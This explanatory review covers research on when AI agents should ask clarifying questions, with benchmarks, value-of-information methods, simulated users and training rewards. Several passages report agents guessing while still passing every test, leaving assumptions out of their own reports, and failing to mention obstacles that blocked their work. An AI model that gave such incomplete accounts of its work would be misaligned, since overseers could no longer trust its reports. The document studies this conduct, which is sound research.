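Tests of the finished work often can't detect that an agent guessed instead of asking. *The tests passed the patch still guessed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small experiment with a programming request that left an important decision open. In five of nine runs, the agent stopped and asked for clarification, as the experiment's rules required. In the other four, it changed the code without asking, and all four versions passed every test. Training that rewarded only passing tests would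 have rewarded these four runs.

Su and Cardie explain chatbots' behaviour in a similar way. People who rate a model's responses during training tend to prefer those that look useful, and a direct answer usually looks more useful than a question, so the model learns not to express uncertainty. This is still a hypothesis, because their experiment didn't examine training, but it would explain why the models recognised so many ambiguous questions and asked about so few. If it is correct, changing what training rewards should help, and researchers have begun to try this.

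### Too many questions, and assumptions instead

Simply encouraging agents to ask more questions is a poor remedy, because they also ask needless ones. Fang and colleagues ran two programming agents, Claude Code and OpenHands, on the same language model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. OpenHands asked a question about 32.5 per cent of the complete problems, which needed no clarification, while Claude Code did so for 5 per cent. Yet on the incomplete problems, OpenHands asked only 8.4 per cent of the necessary questions, compared with 6.3 per cent for Claude Code. In Edwards and Schuster's study, two models solved the same share of issues overall, although Kimi K2.6 asked nearly nine questions per issue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked three.

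Fang and colleagues propose asking only if the answer would change the result. Their method, CONTRA, works through each possible question before putting it to the user:

1. It checks that the question concerns what the program must do and that the request doesn't already answer it.
2. It writes down two plausible answers.
3. It writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on the same inputs.
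4. It keeps the question only if, on at least one input, most programs for one answer agree on a result and most programs for the other agree on a different one.

The majority rule matters because a mistake alone can make one program differ from the others. After each reply, the system checks whether the remaining questions are still worth asking. Averaged over the four models, this raised the share of necessary questions that agents asked to 38.0 per cent, and 45.4 per cent of the questions they asked were necessary. Both figures were higher than the intent agent's, but agents still failed to ask most of the necessary questions. The programs were only about one to two percentage points better than those written by agents that decided for themselves when to ask.

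An agent could apply the same idea to the November report by comparing the figures with both the January and the September budgets. If the same lines are more than 5 per cent off in both comparisons, and by nearly the same amounts, the choice of budget barely affects the comments, and a note at the top of the report would be enough. If the two budgets leave different lines to explain, the agent should ask which one to use.

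An assumption is also the better choice when a mistake is easy to undo. If the agent rounds the figures to the nearest thousand and says so, the accountant can have them changed in a minute. An email to the finance committee can't be taken back, so the agent should ask before sending it, even if it is fairly sure. A wrong assumption wastes more work the longer the agent builds on it. If the accountant learns only at the end of the day that the agent used the wrong ledger, the whole day's work is lost.

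None of this works unless the agent reports its assumptions, and by default agents do so poorly. Fang and colleagues had Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 5, make 40 small changes to real Python projects and briefly describe them. Of the 70 decisions it mentioned, only 4.3 per cent came with an explanation of what the request had left open, and 7.1 per cent with an alternative. Adding a structured report and a separate reviewer model, which compared the request with the finished code, raised these shares to 59.7 and 47.8 per cent. Of the 262 decisions listed in the combined reports, 116 were missing from the agent's own account.

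For example, a developer asks an agent to add support for Brotli, a format for compressing web pages. The agent adds it and reports success, but doesn't mention that users with an older version of another program will go without it, without any warning. A non-programmer would struggle to find this by reading the code, but the agent could have explained it in a sentence.

### What deployed agents do

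Developers of commercial agents have to balance asking against assuming for millions of users at once. The October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec largely lets the model judge whether to cover several readings of a request or ask for clarification, which helps only if the model detects more than one reading.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in actual use, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification on the most complex tasks more than twice as often as users interrupted it. Agents supervised by real people evidently do ask, but the data don't show how often Claude Code should have asked and didn't, because they compare its questions with interruptions rather than with gaps in the instructions.

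Newer models are not always better at reporting problems. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that, in two tests, the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, though they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, so the harness can make up for some of what the model doesn't do itself, at least for this kind of gap. A missing file is much easier to notice than a missing payroll rule, because the agent's attempt to open it fails.

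## Whether agents' questions reach the facts that matter

In the tests by Pu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions as Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the same gain, so the number of questions is a poor guide to their usefulness. Decision theory has a better measure, the value of information, which *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* traces back to work from 1956 and 1966. The formula is:

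value of a question = expected result of the best action after the answer − expected result of the best action now.

The first term is an average over the possible answers, since the agent doesn't know which one it will hear. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who wants a picture of a family having breakfast. The agent could ask what the family is eating or what kind of wood the table is. Either answer would fill a gap in the request, but if the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the question about the table is probably worth more.

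### The same doubt at different stakes

Suppose an accountant tells an agent to pay "the Harris invoice", but two suppliers called Harris have each sent one. The agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to the accountant meaning the larger invoice and 0.3 to the smaller one. At first, the agent only drafts payments. A draft for the right invoice is worth 1, and a draft for the wrong one is worth 0 because the accountant will notice and delete it. If the agent drafts a payment without asking, it picks the larger invoice, and the expected value is 0.7. If it asks first, it always picks the right invoice, and the expected value is 1. The question is therefore worth 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

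Now suppose the agent's payments leave the bank at once, and a wrong payment is worth −5. Paying the larger invoice then has an expected result of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−5) = −0.8, so the agent's best option without asking is to do nothing, which is worth 0. The question is therefore worth 1 − 0 = 1, more than three times as much as before, even though the agent is no more unsure.

A common alternative is to have the agent ask whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, such as 80 per cent. An agent that was 90 per cent sure of the larger invoice would then pay without asking in both situations. But the question would be worth only 0.1 for a draft, compared with 0.6 for a real payment, so a single threshold can't suit both.

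An answer can also reduce the agent's uncertainty without being useful. For example, the agent may not know whether an invoice came by post or by email, but there is no value in asking if the payment is the same either way.

### Subtracting the cost of the interruption

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, describe a framework that sets the value of a question against the cost of interrupting the user, without any additional training. At each turn, the agent goes through four steps:

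1. It estimates how likely each possible intention of the user is.
2. It considers a few questions with a limited set of answers, such as yes or no.
3. For each question, it predicts how likely each answer is and how that answer would change its estimates.
4. It calculates the value of each question and subtracts a fixed cost. If the best question still has a positive value, it asks that question. Otherwise it acts.

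With a cost of 0.4 per question, the agent in the invoice example would ask before a real payment but not before a draft.

Dong and colleagues tested the framework with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four kinds of task: guessing an animal, diagnosing an illness, choosing a flight and shopping online. A correct diagnosis scored ten times as much as a correct animal guess. In one animal example, the agent using the framework settled on the right answer when an agent that waited for 90 per cent confidence would have kept asking. In the paired medical example, the agent with the 90 per cent threshold stopped early with the wrong diagnosis, while the agent using the framework asked several more questions and got it right.

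The framework matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each condition. Its largest gain came when Gemini played the mixed game of animals and diagnoses with a penalty of 0.05 per question, where it scored 5.01 against 3.65. With a penalty of 0.10, it scored 1.38, below the best alternative's 2.28. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96. Asking nothing would have scored 0, so the model presumably overestimated how much its questions would help. The models' probabilities were also less reliable for diagnoses than for animals, which is a concern because the calculation should help most when the stakes are high, as they are in diagnosis.

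The researchers chose the penalty per question themselves and made it the same for every question. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed measure. Each question adds one unit for the interruption, up to one more if it is hard to read, and up to one more if it is avoidable, such as asking a shopper for a price that is on the product page. A language model decides how much to add for readability and avoidability. For pairs of conversations with the same number of questions, human judges agreed with the measure about which took more effort 75 per cent of the time, excluding ties.

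Zhang and colleagues then tested several ways of limiting agents' questions, using eight models on customer-service tasks. A rule adapted from Dong and colleagues' framework did not reduce the burden on the user, which was 30.7 on a 100-point scale compared with 29.5 when agents could ask freely. Limiting agents to between one and three questions per task reduced the burden by 36 to 73 per cent and kept 86 to 94 per cent of the reward. But the adapted rule estimated how much an answer would reveal about the user's needs rather than how much it would improve the result, so the comparison doesn't show that Dong and colleagues' full calculation fails.

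*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* tested that difference more directly. When GPT-5.4 mini answered ambiguous questions, the methods designed to reduce uncertainty were nearly as accurate as the one that calculated the value of information, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions. In simulated cooking tasks, the value-of-information method satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the user's preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model.

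The same method also uses corrections as a source of information. If the accountant will look at a draft anyway and can fix it in a word, producing the draft may be an easier way to learn what they want than asking. When users could correct the agent's answers, the agent asked fewer questions, and the combined number of questions and corrections was also lower. However, the users were simulated and always ready to say what was wrong.

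Whether a question is worth asking also depends on what else the person is doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers a person who divides their attention among several tasks. An agent that searches for a missing fact itself leaves the person free to help with another task, while an agent that asks can work on something else until the person answers. The same question might be worth asking in a quiet week but not on the busy last day of the month.

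### Calculating which facts matter

These methods depend on the model's own estimate of what an answer is worth, so researchers need an independent measure of whether agents ask about the right things. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) provides one with Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks such as routing deliveries, rostering nurses and scheduling machines. The agent receives a short request and the organisation's records. An operator, played by a person or a simulated user, knows four to eight facts that the records leave out or get wrong. Some are rules that staff know but nobody wrote down. Others are recent events, such as a truck breaking down that morning, or errors in the records, such as a carer still listed after their certificate lapsed.

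The agent can question the operator and use optimisation software before it submits a plan. The operator answers questions about particular things, such as one vehicle, but not general questions such as "Are there any other constraints?" If the operator rejects the first plan, the agent can revise it up to twice. The operator can send at most 15 messages in total.

Because every task is a mathematical problem, a program called a solver can find the best plan and score all the others. A plan that breaks one of the day's real conditions is infeasible (nobody could carry it out) and has a loss of 1. For a feasible plan, the loss shows how much worse it is than the best one, as a proportion, and can't exceed 1.

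The solver also calculates how much each hidden fact matters. An agent that hasn't asked about a fact must choose one plan without knowing whether the fact holds or the records are right. The fact's regret is the loss that even the safest plan risks:

regret = the smallest value, over all plans, of max(loss if the fact holds, loss if it does not).

In a made-up example, the cheapest delivery route costs £100 but is infeasible if the driver has to be back by 10:00, and a shorter route costs £120 and works either way. Choosing the cheapest route risks an infeasible plan, a loss of 1. Choosing the shorter one risks paying 20 per cent more than necessary, a loss of 0.2. The shorter route is the safest plan, so the regret is 0.2. If one plan is best whether or not the fact holds, the regret is 0. Unlike the value of information, regret doesn't depend on probabilities, so it measures how much the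 agent could lose by not knowing a fact but not how likely that loss is.

A fact can cost a business money and still have a regret of 0. In a task about blending sweets, the price of glucose syrup has changed from the one in the records, which lowers the maximum profit from $3,250 to $2,800. The best recipe is the same at both prices, so asking about the syrup can't improve the plan. The price of maltose does change the best recipe and has a regret of 0.093. An agent that chose its questions by whether a fact affects profit would ask about both ingredients' prices.

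### A return time and an unwritten limit

The regret of a fact also depends on what the agent already knows. In one of Tang and colleagues' tasks, the agent plans door-to-door rides with two vehicles. The records allow vehicle 1 to return at 11:40, but today it has to be back by 10:00. This earlier deadline has a regret of 0.353 for an agent that knows only the records, which is enough to justify an interruption. The regret is only 0.007 for an agent that knows all the other hidden facts, because those facts have already led it to almost the same plan it would make if it knew the deadline.

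The reverse is true of an unwritten rule that no passenger may ride for more than 25 minutes. On its own it has a regret of 0, since the best plan based on the records keeps to the limit anyway. Once the agent knows the other facts, the regret is 0.141. Presumably the other conditions force the vehicles into longer detours, and only then does the limit rule out a plan. (Unwritten rules like this are one kind of edge case that specialists are needed to identify.)

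This is a problem for agents that judge each question on its own. Both value-of-information methods above look only one question ahead. An agent that did so here would at first find no reason to ask about the length of rides, and would have to reconsider the question after each answer. A dispatcher writing a specification could make the same mistake by leaving out the 25-minute rule because it has never affected an ordinary day's plan.

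To test whether agents can tell important facts from unimportant ones, Tang and colleagues paired some of the relevant facts with "twins". A twin has the same form as a relevant fact but concerns something else, and has a regret of 0 both alone and once the other facts are known. In the ride-planning task, the twin of vehicle 1's return time is that vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40. It sounds just as important, but the same plan is best with or without it. An agent that asks about everything will learn relevant facts and twins equally often, while one that works out what could change its plan will learn relevant facts more often than twins.

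### What the agents found out

Four models each attempted all 43 tasks, with a simulated operator that the researchers had adjusted to answer more like a person. The columns on relevant facts and twins show the average share each agent had learned before submitting its first plan, including any the operator volunteered.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan infeasible | Loss of first plan | Loss when told every fact | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned |
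|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

When facts were missing, the agents' first plan was infeasible in 58 to 98 per cent of tasks, but only 5 to 28 per cent of plans were infeasible when the agents received every fact at the start. Most of the infeasible plans therefore came from facts the agents hadn't found out.

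The three models that asked questions regularly learned 39 to 52 per cent of the relevant facts and 32 to 41 per cent of the twins. The gap for each model was only 5 to 11 percentage points, and some of it could be due to chance because each model attempted each task once. The gap is similar when only the facts that an agent specifically asked about are counted.

On 17 larger tasks with many flights, vessels or clients, the preference for relevant facts over their twins disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions, more than on the smaller tasks, but learned 37 per cent of the relevant facts and 39 per cent of the twins. As the number of things to ask about grows, an agent that doesn't know which ones matter uses up its questions on ones that don't.

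The agents could have chosen better questions by running a solver before asking. For example, an agent could make vehicle 2 return earlier in its own model, see that the best plan stays the same, and skip the question. Tang and colleagues suggest using a solver to rank possible questions in this way but have not tested it. CONTRA applies much the same idea to code by running alternative programs to see whether an answer would change the result.

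The rate of infeasible plans doesn't show how often agents fail at work, because the researchers deliberately chose facts that would spoil a plan made without them. The rule against general questions also makes the tasks harder than they would be in an office, where a dispatcher asked "Is anything unusual today?" would probably mention the broken truck. The comparison between relevant facts and twins is more informative, since the two were equally hard to ask about.

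Rejecting the first plan helped every model. After up to two revisions, the average loss fell to between 0.42 and 0.62. Even GLM-5.3 Flash, which asked almost no questions, improved from 0.98 to 0.62. An agent learns from a rejection that something is wrong, and often which part of the plan, so it can repair the plan without having asked a good question. Tang and colleagues therefore judge the agents' questions by the first plan alone. This is also the fairer test when drivers will start following the plan before anyone can reject it.

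### How people answer

To see how people would answer, Tang and colleagues had 19 participants play the operator in 79 sessions across 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. They ran the same tasks with a default simulated user that worked from a single set of instructions, and with the adjusted version, whose behavior they had based on the participants' replies.

| | People | Default simulated user | Adjusted simulated user |
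|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of a reply, in characters | 24 | 35 | 25 |
| Hidden facts per reply | 1.36 | 1.24 | 1.41 |
| Replies to a wrong plan that omitted the correcting fact | 43% | 7% | 48% |
| Final plan optimal | 82% | 83% | 77% |
| Average loss of the final plan | 0.117 | 0.085 | 0.100 |

People and the default simulated user differed most in how they replied to a wrong plan. People left out the fact needed to correct it 43 per cent of the time, saying only that the plan was wrong or giving a hint. The default simulated user did this 7 per cent of the time. For example, if the agent plans a long route for vehicle 1, a person may reply "That doesn't work", while the simulated user is likely to add that vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00. With that fact, the agent can correct the plan without asking why it failed.

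Tests with such a simulated user can therefore make agents look better at recovering from mistakes than they are. They also show little about whether an agent would ask a useful follow-up question, because it seldom needs one. If researchers train an agent on these replies, it may learn to submit a guess and wait for the correction, which would work poorly with people.

The results differed less than the gap between 43 and 7 per cent would lead one to expect. The agent did better with people at first: its first plan was infeasible in 33 per cent of sessions with people and 48 per cent of runs with the default simulated user. The final plan was infeasible in 8 and 6 per cent respectively, and the average losses of the final plans were also close enough that chance could explain the differences. The agent apparently got the missing facts from people eventually, or found a workable plan without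 those facts. Tests with a simulated user can therefore underestimate an agent's performance with people at one stage of a task and overestimate it at another, and the final score may hide both errors.

The main finding held for both the default and adjusted versions of the simulated user. On 24 of the smaller tasks, DeepSeek's first plan was infeasible 14 times with the default version and 16 times with the adjusted one. When the operator gave every fact in the first message, the first plan was infeasible once or twice. The researchers did not test the other three models with people.

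### How far simulated users differ from people

Researchers have compared simulated users with people most thoroughly in customer service, using tau-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests for an airline or a shop. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in the benchmark's 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The same agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulated users.

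The simulated customers gave more of the necessary details at once than people did. One might open with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, where a person would write "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah". When GPT-4o played the customer, 49 per cent of its messages were polite, compared with 15 per cent of people's, and 1 per cent were short, compared with 29 per cent of people's. An agent that gets every detail in the first message doesn't need to ask for any, so these tests can miss the failures that clarifying questions are supposed to prevent.

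Better instructions for the simulated user did not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues told one model how people behave and retested it on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index. Tang and colleagues had more success with habits copied from human sessions on the same kind of task. Their adjustments roughly halved the measured distance between the simulated replies and people's, but the method only works where such sessions are available.

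The automatic scoring was also unreliable. Participants judged that 70.6 per cent of the conversations tau-bench counted as failures had succeeded, and that a third of those it counted as successes had failed or only partly succeeded. Some of the difference between simulated and human results may therefore come from how the benchmark defines success.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) studied 18 of the shopping tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They sorted the tasks by how often an agent had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated user. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with the simulated user, it succeeded with 30.8 per cent of American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five, it succeeded with only 39 per cent. Chance would produce part of this pattern, since five attempts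 measure a task's difficulty only roughly. But replacing the simulated user while keeping the same agent also changed the success rate across all the shopping tasks by up to 9 percentage points, which is enough to change which of two agents looks better.

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They traced 62.2 per cent of the failures with people to the user, who might have misunderstood the task or followed only part of it. They traced 40 per cent of the failures with simulated users to the user, and attributed more of them to the agent. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would concentrate on the agent's actions and might overlook the need to check what the user had understood.

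The participants in both studies were playing roles. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that a tau-bench customer, simulated or human, starts with an assigned goal, whereas a real customer may give up or decide not to buy. The simulated customer's instructions let it end the conversation only when it has achieved its goal.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) avoided role-play by starting from real conversations with chatbots and having models write the user's next message. Real users who replied pushed back 20.5 per cent of the time when the assistant had challenged something they believed, and 8.2 per cent when it had agreed with them. A simulated user based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1 per cent of the time in both cases. Its replies depended mainly on whether the assistant was right, and it sometimes corrected the belief it was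 supposed to hold, as a specialist checking facts might.

An agent that misunderstood the task would therefore get more help from this simulated user than from most people. But another OpenAI model and two Claude models responded to disagreement much more like people did, though they pushed back too often overall. The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model classified the replies.

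Some evidence, however, suggests that simulated users can be hard to tell from real ones. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark built from real programming sessions, asked four people to pick the real user's session from pairs of real and simulated ones. They chose the simulated one 46 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Simulated users may be more convincing in programming, where messages tend to be short and technical. But a conversation can look natural and still give the agent too much help. For example, a person who reads "Vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00" has no reason to suspect that a real dispatcher would have left it out.

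Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, show how easily such faults escape notice. They gave simulated users ten kinds of fault, such as approving broken work, revealing every requirement at the start or favouring one agent. Four existing methods for judging simulated users detected at most six of the ten. Some of the methods' overall scores even rose when simulated users were told to accept broken work. The researchers' own set of measures detected all ten, although they had designed it with these faults in mind. When they applied it to six simulated users in 351 real sessions, the one that ranked agents most accurately was not the one that behaved most like the original users.

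Simulated users remain useful for comparing many agents quickly, and Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds. Even the results with people leave open how domain experts would answer, because Tang and colleagues' participants were not specialists in the tasks. The researchers gave them written notes with the hidden facts, a check of each plan against the real conditions, and optional hints about which note a question concerned, to let them answer as readily as an expert who has the facts in mind.

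The study therefore tested whether people pass on facts they can read, not whether experts can recall what they know. The people had the correcting fact in front of them, but their replies omitted it 43 per cent of the time. A working dispatcher might do better, because they would see at once why a plan fails and might say so. They might do worse if they have followed the 25-minute rule for so long that they think of it only when a plan breaks it.

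## Training agents to ask better questions

In Tang and colleagues' planning tasks, agents were only slightly more likely to learn the facts that mattered than similar facts that didn't. Researchers are now trying to train models to choose better questions, mostly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. This takes thousands of conversations and a score for each one. Few people would take part in that many, so researchers build the conversations from tasks whose full details they already have.

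### Hiding details and rewarding their recovery

The usual recipe has five steps:

1. Take a complete specification and split it into separate details.
2. Hide some of the details and have a language model rewrite the rest as a request that a person might plausibly send.
3. Let the model in training put clarifying questions to a simulated user that has the complete specification.
4. Have the model write out what it now thinks the user wants, or do the task.
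5. Check how much of the hidden information it recovered, and use the result as the reward.

Pranav M R and colleagues applied the recipe to requests for images. They started from long descriptions of photographs, kept 479 with at least 20 separate details, and hid 1 to 15 details in each. One resulting request is for a view looking up at a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a pole, with two birds on a light pole in the corner. The eight hidden details include the black horse and buggy on the sign, the blue sky and a tree.

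A language model gives each detail a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it affects the picture. After the conversation, the assistant writes a full description for the image generator, and a judge (again a language model) checks whether the description contains each hidden detail. The score is

recovered utility = total weight of the hidden details in the description ÷ total weight of all hidden details.

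The eight weights for the caution sign add up to 5.4. An assistant that recovers only the horse and buggy (0.9) and the blue sky (0.7) scores 1.6 ÷ 5.4 ≈ 0.30. With equal weights, it scores 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25. The researchers used equal weights in training, and this choice did not change the rankings in any of their tests.

They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters. The model held 32 separate conversations for each request, and they rewarded each conversation by how far its score was above or below the average. If the model would have guessed the blue sky anyway, nearly all 32 descriptions include it, so asking about it barely raises a conversation's score relative to the others. A question that reveals the horse and buggy when most of the other conversations missed it raises the score clearly above the average.

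The simulated user was instructed to answer only what the assistant asked, give one detail at a time and decline open-ended questions. A patient version answered one question for each hidden detail. An impatient version could stop earlier and answered about two-thirds as many on average.

On 78 test requests with the patient user, the untrained model recovered 27.7 per cent of the hidden details and the trained model recovered 78.2 per cent. When the models could not ask questions, they recovered 14.8 and 13.6 per cent respectively, so training improved the model's questions but barely changed its guesses.

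Training a model with impatient users made it no better at dealing with them. It recovered 65.9 per cent of the details, compared with 69.1 per cent for the model trained with patient users. When the trained models could decide when to stop asking questions, they stopped too early, and their average recovery fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. The number of questions had always been fixed during training, so the models had not been trained to decide when to stop.

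### A test with 76 people

The researchers then ran a preregistered study with real people to test the model trained with patient users. The 76 participants completed 456 rounds, half with the trained model and half with the untrained one. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt for it, and answered up to 15 questions one at a time, stopping whenever they liked. The assistant then wrote the final description, and an image generator produced one picture. Participants expected a bonus for a close match.

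The researchers measured the match with a model that converts texts and images into lists of numbers and compares the lists' directions. A score of 1 means the directions are the same. The first two rows of the table show how much closer the final version was to the original than the participant's own prompt was.

| Average per round | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in match, description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
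| Gain in match, image | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |

After the researchers accounted for the photograph and the number of questions, the trained model's advantage was 0.034 for the description (95 per cent confidence interval 0.016 to 0.052) and 0.014 for the image (0.005 to 0.024). The questions therefore helped about twice as much as before training, but both gains are small on this scale. The researchers did not ask participants whether they liked the pictures better.

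People saved time by answering fewer questions. Between rounds with the same number of questions, the estimated difference in time was two seconds, far too small to distinguish from chance. The trained model's questions were each about 21 words longer than the untrained model's, and people's answers were each about 17 words longer. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stopped once they felt they had said enough. The longer questions may also have discouraged people from answering another.

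The trained model's questions were also broader. The untrained model would ask "What color are the lanterns?", whereas the trained one tended to ask questions like "What should be included in the foreground". In the simulated conversations, the model had asked specifically for 18 per cent of the hidden details that the simulated user revealed, and only by topic for 81 per cent. Someone with a photograph in front of them can answer a broad question by describing what they see, but an accountant asked "What should be included in the comments?" has to answer from memory, and may well repeat what they have already written.

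Participants could look at the photograph for as long as they liked, but they left out details that they supplied when asked a few questions. This is good evidence that training agents with simulated users can help real people express more of what they are able to say.

### One reward for what to ask, another for when

An agent also has to decide whether to ask at all. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained models to decide whether and how to ask, using a method called CIGAsk. Their main test uses questions about financial tables. For example, a user asks "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" when the table has one figure for 2018 and another for 2019.

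The first reward measures how much the user's reply helps. A frozen copy of the model, which training does not change, estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the reply:

information reward = log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without it).

As an invented example, suppose the frozen copy at first gives the correct figure a probability of 0.2. If the reply names the year and raises the probability to 0.8, the reward is log(0.8 ÷ 0.2) ≈ 1.39. If the reply only repeats the original question, the probability stays at 0.2 and the reward is 0. CIGAsk limits this reward and scales it down before adding it to the score for the final answer.

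The second reward depends on labels marking which questions are ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 if it asks for clarification on an ambiguous question, and loses 0.3 if it answers an ambiguous question without asking or asks for clarification on a clear one. Answering a clear question directly earns no bonus, because otherwise a model could collect the bonus on most questions by never asking.

The table compares CIGAsk with several alternatives, all using Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. The answer score runs from 0 to 1 and measures overlap with the correct answer.

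| Method | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: answer directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt: always ask first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt: choose at each step | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| Training on example conversations only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |
| CIGAsk without the information reward | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| CIGAsk without the ambiguity reward | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |

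Prompting could change how often the model asked clarifying questions, but it did not teach the model what information was missing. When told to ask first, the model asked every time. When given the choice, it asked more often about clear questions than ambiguous ones, so it had evidently not learned to tell them apart. Its clarifying questions were often poorly worded, too. For the carryforward question, a prompted model asked "Could you provide more context?", and the simulated user repeated that it meant the operating loss carryforward. The model then gave a wrong figure. A model can ask for more context without identifying what is missing, because that request fits any question. CIGAsk asked which period the user meant, was told the end of 2019, and gave the right figure.

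The last two rows separate the effects of the rewards. The model rarely asked without the ambiguity reward, while without the information reward it still asked often but gave worse answers afterward (0.700 compared with 0.768). The answer score also fell, to 0.607, when the model in training, rather than a frozen copy of it, calculated the reward for its questions, perhaps because the scoring standard kept changing as the model changed.

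Asking about 26 per cent of clear questions is a bigger problem than it looks, because only about 16 per cent of the questions in this data set are ambiguous. Out of 100 questions, CIGAsk would ask about 14 ambiguous ones and 22 clear ones, so around 60 per cent of its interruptions would be unnecessary. The same method did far better with Google's Gemma-2-9B, which asked about 81 per cent of ambiguous questions and only 3 per cent of clear ones, so about one interruption in six would be unnecessary.

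### Important and answerable questions about software

One way to train an agent to ask better questions is to score each question by its effect on the result. The result is easy to check when it is one figure in a table, but on a long task an agent has to do the whole job after every question, thousands of times. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) therefore worked out beforehand which kinds of information help programming agents, and rewarded questions about those.

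They removed different kinds of information from reports of software faults and had an agent attempt 700 of the shortened versions. Its success rate fell from 43.8 to 23.7 per cent. They then estimated how much each kind of information contributed, using Shapley values, which average the effect of adding one item over the possible combinations of the others. The table's second column shows these weights, and the other two show how the questions asked by OpenAI's GPT-5 and by the trained model were distributed across the kinds of information.

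| Kind of information | Weight | GPT-5's questions | Trained model's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error information, such as an error message | 0.340 | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| How to carry out the repair | 0.184 | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Software version and environment | 0.163 | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| Steps that reproduce the fault | 0.143 | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| Expected behaviour | 0.105 | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| External references | 0.065 | 2.2% | 5.5% |

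The estimates are too uncertain to establish the exact order. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also argue that people most often leave out information that matters less, but their figures conflict. They write that expected behaviour is missing from 65 per cent of badly specified reports, while their table gives that figure for error information. If the table is right, the most useful information is also the most often missing.

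A question about something important is no use if the user can't answer it. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one did not. Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see, copy or do, such as the Python version or the error message. Unanswerable ones often asked how the program worked internally ("What is the middleware execution order?") or for an opinion about the ideal set-up. The same distinction probably holds in other fields. An accountant, for example, is more likely to know which budget the committee approved than which table in the accounting software stores it.

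The reward gives equal weight to four scores for each set of questions:

- the share that the request doesn't already answer;
- the share that are neither repetitive nor so general that they would suit any report;
- the share that the user can answer;
- the average weight of the information they ask about.

A set of questions that scores too low on one check earns no reward for the later ones. Without the first check, for example, a model could earn easy rewards by asking for an exit code the user has already given.

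The trained model, CLARITI, also has 8 billion parameters. It asks all its questions in one message before a separate agent starts the repair. On 250 shortened reports, the agent solved 22.4 per cent without questions, 35.6 per cent with GPT-5's questions and 36.8 per cent with CLARITI's. With the full reports, it solved 41.6 per cent. CLARITI's lead over GPT-5 is only three reports, so the two are best treated as equal, but CLARITI asked fewer questions per report (3.0 against 5.1).

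One bug report described unwanted spaces in a PDF. CLARITI asked for screenshots, an example that reproduced the problem and the software versions. GPT-5's questions included one that few people who report bugs could answer: whether the spaces were explicit or came from "TeX glue", the stretchable spacing used by the underlying typesetting program.

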